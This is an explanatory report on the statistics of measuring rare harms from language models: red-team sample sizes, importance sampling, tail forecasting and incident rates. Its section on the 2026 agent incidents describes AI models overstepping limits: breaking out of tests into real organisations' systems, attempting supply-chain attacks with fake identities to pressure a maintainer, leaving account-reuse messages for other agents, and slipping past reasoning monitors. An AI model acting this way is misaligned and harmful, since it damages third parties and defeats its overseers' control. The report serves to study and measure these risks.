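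The same arithmetic applies to aircraft software, where the targets are stricter. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered systems that must fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Their own calculation assumes a tester with no prior opinion about the failure rate. After *t* hours without a failure, the program has about an even chance of running another *t* hours without one, so a test supports predictions only for a period about as long as the test itself. They doubted that other evidence, such as formal proofs or experience with earlier products, could close the gap between what testing can show and what the target requires.

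Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can send 300,000 prompts in parallel, but judging the replies is harder. A judge that misses some harmful replies weakens the bound. If it misses 23.6% of them, as FAR.AI's evaluators did with successful jailbreaks, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 3.9/*n*. Judges also flag harmless replies. Even the HarmBench classifier, which did so least often in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, would flag about 1,800 harmless replies in 300,000, and people would have to read every flagged reply to learn whether any was harmful.

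The trials must also be independent and come from the population the bound is meant to describe. If 300,000 prompts consist of ten near-copies of each of 30,000 templates, the bound may be as loose as 1 in 10,000.

### The evidential ceiling

Another way to assess a clean result is to ask how far it should change someone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the system causes harm at a worrying rate *p*. Under the second, it does so at an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio for a clean run of *n* independent trials is

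Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*.

Multiplying the prior odds of the worrying rate by Λ gives the new odds. Suppose a tester starts with even odds between a rate of 0.1% and a rate of 0.05%. If 520 prompts produce no failures, Λ is 0.77, so the probability of the 0.1% rate falls from 50% to about 44%. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, again with even odds, the same result lowers the probability of the 1% rate to about 7%.

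Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can move belief within a fixed testing budget. For Λ to reach a chosen threshold τ, the number of clean trials must be at least about

*n* ≈ −ln τ / [*p*(1 − *r*)].

The threshold τ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Someone who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a τ of 0.01. The table gives the number of clean trials needed for several aims when *r* is one half.

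| Aim | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worse rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Exclude *p* with 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If a tester can run at most 100,000 trials, a benchmark with zero failures cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. In that case, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

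The paper's audit applies these formulas to eight test suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. If a run produces no failures, seven of the suites are large enough to rule out a 1% harm rate, but none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. The audit uses only the suites' sizes and assumes the harm rates, so it doesn't show how well any suite detects harm. Two of the eight aren't designed to elicit harm. XSTest checks whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam.

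The paper claims that, at a rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, since one failure in 520 is 0.19%, which is closer to 0.5% than to 1%. This comparison concerns only rates. Kaur treats separately whether the system can produce the harm at all, and one reproducible failure is enough to show that it can.

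The same reasoning applies to skilled attackers, but each trial is then a whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different tester who starts again without the first tester's notes. In Kaur's illustration, if a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth. If it would instead break 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. A high success rate against unsafe models therefore isn't enough to make a failed campaign reassuring. Testers need to try the campaign on a model they know to be unsafe. They also need to estimate how often it would break an acceptable model, which is harder.

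*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* is a recent preprint by a single author, who claims no new mathematics and traces the zero-failure bound to a 1983 medical paper. Anyone can check the formulas, but the limit of 100,000 trials is more debatable, because a large developer could run many more if it had a judge good enough to score them. A benchmark run with no failures also bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those in the benchmark. In Kaur's measurements, prompts within AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to each other as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries.

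### Making a rare failure common, then correcting for it

These sample sizes apply when the harm occurs at its natural rate during the test. With importance sampling, a tester can sometimes use a smaller sample by choosing inputs or outputs that make the harm more common and then giving each failure less weight. The weight is the probability of the case in the population of interest divided by its probability in the test.

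The medicine chatbot's red teamers wrote 10% of their prompts about children's doses, which come up in only 0.5% of real conversations. Each of the 40 failures therefore gets a weight of 0.5/10, or 0.05. The weighted total is 2 failures in 2,000 prompts, or 0.1%, the same as the pharmacists' estimate. In a real exercise with human testers, nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate such weights.

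Software can supply those probabilities. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that any red-teaming method can yield an estimate of this kind if the tester can compute the weights. They tried it on very small models with one, two or four layers. Each "harm" was the model ranking a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its top choice, given random inputs such as strings of Python code. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and input type to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

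Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the target token more likely. Another method, which did not search, ran the model on ordinary inputs and recorded its internal activations, the numbers from which it computes its output. It split each set into two parts, recombined parts from different inputs, and counted how often the combinations would produce the token. With *n* inputs this gives *n*² combinations, but the estimate is right only if the two parts are independent. Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

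A serious weakness of importance sampling is that its estimate is zero if the search finds no input that produces the target, even when the true probability is small but not zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates before scoring them, partly to deal with such zeros. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this adjustment uses the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. They propose a scoring rule that can handle zeros and a method that breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, an event with a probability of one in a million could be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the step before.

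When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the recombination method could score better because it tends to overestimate, so a tester looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it. Parulekar and Liu's method samples from a fitted approximation of the model's activations, so a poor fit biases the result.

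Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to a problem closer to real harms, estimating the chance that a model's reply to a fixed request would be harmful. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. The model's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random replies per request, the judge scored at least one reply as harmful for 74% of the requests.

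To avoid sampling 10,000 times, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, which made refusals less likely. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version writes a harmful reply one time in 1,000 and the original writes it one time in 10 million, the weight is 0.0001. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. At that probability, 500 replies from ordinary sampling would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

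They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A very low estimate for one prompt is therefore poor evidence of how the model will respond to other people who word the same request differently.

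The method needs access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading products. It also depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. A harmless reply that both versions are equally likely to write has a weight of 1. If the judge wrongly labels one such reply in a sample of 500 as harmful, the estimate rises by 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 times a true rate of 1 in 10,000. If the original model sometimes causes harm in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample won't show the error. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies per request, which is too few to confirm a probability of one in 8 million.

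*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, two papers on these methods, appeared in September 2026. The second deals with models whose internals the tester can't see.

### Forecasting from the worst queries in a test

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood, can be used to extrapolate from a test to a much larger deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied it to queries. The paper measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given behaviour when someone sends it once. Even if no query in a test has produced the behaviour, some have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones help estimate what a larger set would contain.

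The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should decrease roughly in a straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to higher scores.

As an invented example, suppose the top 1% of queries in a test of 1,000 have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.01%, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.1%. Between these two thresholds, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Extending this trend as a straight line cuts −ln *p* by another quarter for each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 5.18 and then 3.89. The worst of 100,000 queries is then forecast to have an elicitation probability of about 2%, twenty times that of the worst query in the test.

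For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the top ten.

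Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, because a computer can calculate that without sampling, but actual dangerous instructions can take many forms. In a smaller experiment that sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

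The forecasts assume that attackers don't adapt and that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. A new jailbreak can quickly make the second assumption false. The forecasts also depend on ten queries, which may not reach far enough into the tail to show its shape. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, so a forecast for billions of queries assumes that the pattern continues beyond the range anyone has checked.

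Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates. They put 30% of 7,725 reworded requests in a test set and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. This forecast was fairly easy, because a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both sets. Real users would also make requests that appear in neither set.

### How much a list of failures leaves out

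A list of failures can also help estimate how much remains undiscovered. Suppose a random sample of conversations with the medicine chatbot contains 40 wrong doses of 12 kinds, such as tenfold errors and confusion between two strengths of syrup. Five of the kinds appear only once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of failures, which gives 5/40, or 12.5%.

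Of the 40 failures, 35 share their kind with at least one other failure on the list. The other five are each the only one of their kind, so each would have been a new kind if it had come last. In a random sample, any failure could equally well have come last, so 5/40 is a natural estimate of the chance that the next failure will be a new kind. Because this estimate rests on only five cases, the true chance could easily be half or twice as large.

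This is the chance that a given failure is of a new kind. If the 40 failures came from 40,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is about 5 in 40,000, or 1 in 8,000. At a million conversations a month, that is around 125 wrong doses a month of kinds the team has never seen. The estimate doesn't show what those kinds are or how dangerous they would be.

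In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought this idea to software testing from ecology, where researchers catch insects in a rainforest and estimate how many species they have missed. His "species" were the paths that inputs took through a program and whether the program crashed. He ran a fuzzer, a tool that generates many test inputs, on a widely used image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million.

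The library never crashed during the test. Any crash would have been a new species, so the chance that the next input causes a crash can't exceed the chance that it reveals a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a survey of the field, gives the same bound for tests that have exposed no errors. For independent inputs, the rule of three would give a tighter bound, about 2 in 100 million after 24 hours. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue, because it tracks how fast the search is finding new behaviour of any kind.

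Ecologists also estimate the total number of species. Apart from a small correction, the formula Böhme uses adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number already seen, where *f*₁ is the number of species seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. If five of the chatbot's 12 kinds of failure appeared once and three appeared twice, the estimated total would be 12 + 25/6, or about 16.

### Why red-team logs break the estimate

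The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every case is an independent draw from the same distribution. Böhme's fuzzer violates this assumption because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that found new paths. In trials on six programs, his estimates still became more accurate as tests grew longer, but they could miss sudden jumps. Ten minutes into one run, a related method predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the program's statements after five more minutes, but it reached 83.3%. Böhme also restricts his claims to inputs the fuzzer can generate.

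Human red teamers depart from the assumption much further, even when they search for harms in sensible ways, and the estimate can end up too low or too high. Suppose someone finds one of the 12 kinds of failure easy to reproduce and adds 60 more examples of it. The estimate falls from 5/40 to 5/100, although the team has learned nothing about what it hasn't found. If the testers instead move on as soon as they have logged a kind once, the list has 12 failures of 12 kinds and the estimate is 100%.

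A change of tactics is a bigger problem for the estimate, which covers only what more of the same searching would find. Anthropic's crowdworkers made almost 39,000 attacks without the kind of role play that its own staff found effective. Their log could not be used to estimate how many failures that approach would uncover, because their attacks had practically no chance of including it.

The estimate also depends on how the team defines a kind of failure. If the team treats a wrong dose of each medicine as a separate kind, many more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The team should define the categories before counting, and someone who doesn't know the running total should assign failures to them.

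To make the estimate usable, a team could set aside part of its budget for random sampling. It would draw prompts from a fixed source, such as real conversations or a prompt generator whose settings don't change, and log every attempt, including failures. Recording each prompt's chance of selection would also allow importance sampling. The team could spend the rest of the budget on adaptive searching, log those results separately, and mark which entries were copied from or built on earlier ones.

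A team can apply the same reasoning to adaptive searching by counting testers instead of prompts. Suppose 20 testers come from the same pool, and five kinds of failure each appear in only one tester's log. The next tester should then find about 5/20 new kinds on average, or one for every four additional testers. This estimate requires all testers to have the same time and instructions and no access to each other's findings. Using Microsoft's shared spreadsheet from the start would invalidate the estimate, but testers could open it after the independent round.

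## Harm rates in systems in use

Once people are using a product, its developer can sample real conversations to estimate how often a harm occurs. The public mostly learns about harm from AI through incident reports, such as complaints, lawsuits and news stories about single cases. These reports are useful for identifying harms, including some that no red team thought of, but they can't be used to estimate a rate because they leave out the uses in which nothing went wrong and the failures that nobody reported.

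### Incident counts without a denominator

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the count of observed harms the numerator and the number of opportunities for harm the denominator. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more failures, or twice as many people may be using the systems. The right response depends on the cause, which can't be determined from the count alone.

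For the medicine chatbot, the number of complaints is

complaints = conversations × share with a wrong dose × share of wrong doses that someone notices and reports.

If a chatbot has a million conversations a month, gives a wrong dose in 0.1% of them, and gets one complaint for every 50 wrong doses, its developer receives 20 complaints a month. If the traffic, the error rate or the share of errors reported doubles, the developer receives 40. A developer who knows the traffic can check whether growth explains the increase, but still can't tell whether the chatbot got worse or the complaint button became more visible. To estimate the rate of wrong doses, the developer needs to know both the number of conversations and the share of wrong doses that users report.

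Self-driving cars come closest to meeting both conditions. US regulators require companies to report crashes and can find out how many miles the cars drove, so they can compare crashes per million miles between companies. Recruitment software is much harder to assess. Nearly all of the largest American companies use software to track applicants, but Santoro points out that nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

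Analysts in hospitals could divide the number of patients harmed by the number of AI outputs, recommendations that a clinician responds to, or patient encounters in which a system was active. If ten patients came to harm in a year with a million outputs, 50,000 recommendations and 20,000 encounters, the rate would be 1 per 100,000 outputs, 1 per 5,000 recommendations or 1 per 2,000 encounters. To show that the AI caused the harm, analysts would also need a comparison with patients treated without it. Santoro also wants the rates broken down by race, gender and insurance status, because an average can hide a high rate in one group.

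Incident lists can have an unclear numerator too. The OECD runs a monitor that collects both incidents and hazards, meaning events that could lead to harm. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) covers a product launch. Four days later, the OECD added *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), which covers a dispute about citations in mathematics and the same model's hacking abilities. Both entries are useful for finding risks to investigate, but counting each entry as a harm would count the same model twice within a week, including once for its release.

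### Sampling conversations and screening them

A random sample of logged conversations avoids these problems because the sampler knows how many conversations it was drawn from and doesn't rely on complaints. The sampler still has to choose a unit, such as messages or users. If 1% of users write half of all messages, about half of a random sample of messages will come from that 1%, whereas a random sample of users gives each person equal weight. The sampling period also matters, since parents probably ask about more doses in winter, when more children have fevers. Some conversations may be unavailable because users deleted them or a business customer's contract forbids the developer to read them.

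The main obstacle to measuring harm rates in systems in use is the time it takes to review conversations. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a reviewer has to read an average of 50,000 conversations to find five cases. At two minutes each, that takes about 1,700 hours. Developers can reduce the work by running a classifier over all the conversations and having people read only the ones it flags.

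Suppose the true rate of harmful conversations is 0.1%, and the classifier flags 95% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. In total it flags 10,940 conversations, or about 1.1%, and about 9% of those are harmful. The table repeats the calculation for other true rates.

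| True rate | Conversations flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 1% |

A developer who reported the flagged share as the prevalence would overstate a 0.1% harm rate elevenfold. The flagged share is also nearly useless for tracking a rare harm over time. If the true rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, a 90% reduction, the flagged share would fall only from 1.09% to 1.01%. A slight change in how people phrase harmless questions could hide that drop.

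The correction for judge error is sensitive here to small errors in the assumed false positive rate. If the tester knows that the false positive rate is exactly 1%, the correction gives the true harm rate of 0.1%. If the tester believes it is 0.9%, the corrected estimate is about 0.2%, twice the true rate. Estimating a false positive rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point would require people to label nearly 40,000 harmless conversations.

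Reading a random sample of the flags works better. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,940 flagged conversations and confirm 87, the estimate for all the flags is about 950 real cases, give or take 200. The missed cases are harder to estimate because there are only 50 among the 989,060 unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read 1,000 of these conversations will probably find none, and by the rule of three, finding none is still compatible with almost 3,000 missed cases. Confirmed flags therefore give a fairly good lower bound on prevalence but a poor upper bound. Setting the classifier to flag more conversations would catch some of the missed cases, but reviewers would also have more false alarms to read.

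Reading people's conversations about their health or their marriages also intrudes on their privacy. A language model can instead summarise each conversation without names or other identifying details and group similar summaries, so that analysts see only groups that contain enough different users. Anthropic uses a tool of this kind, Clio, to study what people do with its Claude models. The method suits common uses better than rare harms, because a minimum group size can hide a harm that only a few users have encountered. Alternatively, a developer can publish only the number of conversations a classifier flags, but without reading those conversations, nobody can find out how many of the flags are false.

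### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

The most detailed company figures on sensitive conversations concern people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of conversation are, each as a share of two different totals. It also estimates how much unsatisfactory replies fell after an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model.

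| Sign in the conversation | Users active in a week | Messages | Fall in unsatisfactory replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Possible suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

The two columns of rates aren't interchangeable. Someone in distress may send one worrying message among dozens of ordinary ones, so the share of messages can be much lower than the share of people. The definitions also differ in the suicide row, where the figure for users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

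A weekly share can't be read as a yearly one either. For every 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. With a constant user base, the share over a year would be 0.15% if the same people showed these signs every week, and 7.8% if different people did each week.

All six percentages describe what users wrote, so they measure how often sensitive situations come up in ChatGPT conversations, not how often ChatGPT makes them worse. Many of these people would be in distress even if they had never used a chatbot. Bad replies are the harm a developer can most directly reduce, but OpenAI gives only the relative fall in them. A 65% fall could take the share of unsatisfactory replies from 40% to 14%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Out of a million messages, about 500 would contain signs of suicidal thoughts or plans. If each got one reply, about 70 replies would be unsatisfactory at a rate of 14%, and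 three or four at 0.7%.

OpenAI calls the estimates its best at the time and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. In footnotes, it compares the task to screening for a rare disease and accepts some false positives in order to detect more real cases. The post doesn't give the detector's sensitivity or false positive rate. A detector that flagged 1% of harmless messages couldn't produce a raw figure as low as 0.01%, so either OpenAI's detector has a far lower false positive rate or most of its false positives were removed afterwards.

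OpenAI also tests its models on difficult conversations before release, partly because such conversations are rare in real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls these tests "Production Benchmarks". The name can mislead because OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. In more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations, an automated grader scored the August version of GPT-5 as 27% compliant with OpenAI's guidelines and the October version as 92%. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so the October version's remaining 8% isn't the share of distressed users who get a bad reply.

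Even experts disagree about which replies are bad. Clinicians who rated the same replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Analyzing more conversations wouldn't resolve those disagreements, and a different panel of clinicians could produce a different harm rate from the same conversations.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other organisations then searched their own records. Their findings show how an unexpected harm leads to a measurement, and how easily people can use the numbers collected in the process to calculate a rate of something other than that harm.

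Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of these runs hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a fictional target and finding a hidden piece of information. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. Anthropic had also left off the misuse safeguards it normally puts on its products.

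Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how often Claude attacks a real system when it can, because any run without a working connection gave it no opportunity. All six runs took place in environments from one supplier, Irregular, so they aren't independent failures. According to a commentary in SC Media, Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to the same underlying issue.

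The numerator was also incomplete. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The four incidents comprise seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched. This rate is about 3,000 times lower than in the first review, almost entirely because Anthropic searched many more transcripts of other kinds, so the rate has no useful meaning. The wider search is still good evidence that few similar incidents had gone unnoticed in Anthropic's records.

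While a test was under way, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted security challenges on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

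Ten of the 122 runs (8%) included unsanctioned actions, but the rate differed greatly between models. AISI attributes 17 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), one of Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, the overall rate would probably have been higher.

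The 95% confidence interval for nine in 43 runs is about 10% to 36%, but it assumes that the runs were independent, and these influenced one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

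#### Measuring the behaviour afterwards

AISI next tested for this harm, a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes using Petri to simulate the whole exercise, including the internet and the people on it, so that no attack could reach real people. The cyber classifiers were off again. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) adds that GPT-5.5 faced fewer of the starting scenarios and that people sorted the runs into stages of attack by hand after the tests.

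The comparison between Astra and Sol is meaningful here because AISI defined the event and used the same kind of simulation for both. The setup may still have affected them differently. According to Help Net Security, Astra frequently asked for permission before an attack, and an automated reply left the decision to Astra's judgement, which Astra sometimes treated as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. If the reply had been a plain refusal, Astra's rate might have been lower, while the other two models' rates would have stayed the same. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the models may have known they were in a simulation.

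OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results may be right for the tasks tested. A model could respect limits in one kind of exercise and ignore them in another, so neither ranking establishes which model is better behaved in general. AISI's test deserves more weight on supply-chain attacks because AISI designed it around that behaviour.

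Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because this was true, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

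The table sets out what each of these figures counts.

| Figure | Event counted | Runs it describes | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 141,006 (Anthropic) | Break-in at a real organisation | Past cyber tests with possible internet access | Open by mistake |
| 10 in 122 (AISI) | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | One exercise with seven models | Open by design |
| 29.2% and 6.3% (AISI) | Completed supply-chain attack | Scenarios given to Astra and Sol | Simulated |
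| About 80% and 30% (Anthropic) | Severely harmful action | A recreation of one incident | Simulated |

Adding the first two rows would give 16 in 141,128, or about 0.01%. Anthropic's large denominator would hide AISI's result, and the total would mix break-ins with a wider range of actions. Runs also differ in length. Those in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and a model that works for a day has more chances to do harm than one that works for ten minutes. A rate per hour would therefore be closer to crashes per mile than a rate per run is.

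The figures in the table all come from tests that turned off a model's usual safeguards and asked it to attack something, so none of them measures prevalence. To estimate prevalence, a developer would have to sample its customers' agent sessions, with the safeguards on, and look for the same actions. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but that is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed such activity.

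### What logs leave out

The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach after its first review had not detected the intrusions, so a list based on victims' reports would have included neither case. Automated monitoring can also miss such incidents. When Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they missed the worst case, the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated and the monitors relied on that description.

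Other harms never enter the logs. If a parent gets a wrong dose from the medicine chatbot and gives it to a child, the developer's log contains the wrong answer but not whether the child became ill. A scammer can generate a polite letter and send it by email, and the conversation will look like ordinary office work. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer usually has no logs. Hospital records, police reports or user surveys could supply part of the numerator for such harms, although tracing a case to a particular system is often difficult.

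Observation also produces estimates late, only after the first users have encountered the harm. A rare harm may take months to appear in a sample, and by then the developer may have changed the model, so the estimate would describe a product that nobody uses any more. A limited release to a few thousand people shortens the delay, but it reveals little about a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, and early users may ask different questions from later ones.

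Usually only the developer can draw the sample, so outsiders have to accept its definition of the harm, its denominator and its choice of which results to publish. OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools will change. A developer can deal with this by keeping a sample of old conversations, where its privacy rules allow, and scoring them under both the old and new definitions. If the rate in the same conversations drops from 0.15% to 0.10%, the new definition accounts for the difference. An outside auditor with access to the logs could repeat the scoring without relying on the company's labels.

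## How published studies, company reports and official guidance treat the two

Few outsiders see a developer's logs, so most rely on research papers, company reports and whatever the law makes developers disclose. Developers mostly separate identifying harms from measuring them when they explain what red teaming is for, but the distinction is less clear when they turn findings into tests. Researchers more often describe a search for harms and report its result as a rate.

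### What research papers report

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the field's early work had no agreed definition of red teaming and no standard for reporting it. They compared six exercises, including the DEF CON contest and the tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and classified 104 research papers. In 20 of the papers, people tested models by hand, and in another 42 they also used AI to write attacks or spot errors. Of the rest, 14 used search algorithms and 28 attacked a specific part of a system, such as its handling of less common languages.

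Red teaming worked well for finding harms, exposing harmful behaviour in all six exercises that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But Feffer and colleagues worried that outsiders would expect too much of exercises that are "much more qualitative, subjective and exploratory" than they realise. Specific examples of harmful behaviour became public in only three of the six cases.

"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" includes a list of questions for future red teams. One is whether the exercise is meant to illustrate a few vulnerabilities, find a broad range of them, or assess the risk of a specific one. The first two aims call for identification and the third for measurement, so a team that answers the question in advance has largely decided which kind of evidence it needs. The paper also recommends that reports cover, at a minimum, the resources used,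 success against the stated goals, the mitigation steps and any other evaluations. This is less helpful here, because a team could supply all four and still publish a success rate without saying who judged success or how many attempts it counted.

Besides comparing eight evaluators, Wan and colleagues reviewed how published papers define and report harm. In June 2025 they searched the main publication venues for language technology, human-computer interaction and AI, and found 433 papers. Two of the researchers screened the abstracts and kept 99 papers, then read those in full and kept 76. A paper can appear in several rows of this table.

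| What the paper reports or relies on | Papers, of 76 |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 66 |
| Harm score | 21 |
| Diversity of the attacks | 11 |
| Average number of attempts | 6 |
| Definition of harm taken from earlier work | 23 |
| Definition left to the model that judges | 18 |
| The authors' own definition of harm | 5 |
| No definition of harm | 23 |

Of the 76 papers, 66 report an ASR and 23 don't define harm, so at least 13 report an ASR without defining harm. Readers of those papers have to work out what counted as harm from the judge, which can be hard when the judge is a list of refusal phrases, as it is in 14 of the 76. Few papers report how varied the attacks were or how many attempts they took, although both help in judging a search.

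Borrowing a definition can make papers easier to compare, but it causes problems when the requests come from one source and the judge from another. For example, AdvBench includes requests for fake news and fake reviews, but OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation. In the evaluator comparison, OpenAI Moderation missed 35 harmful responses, 23 of which answered requests for misinformation.

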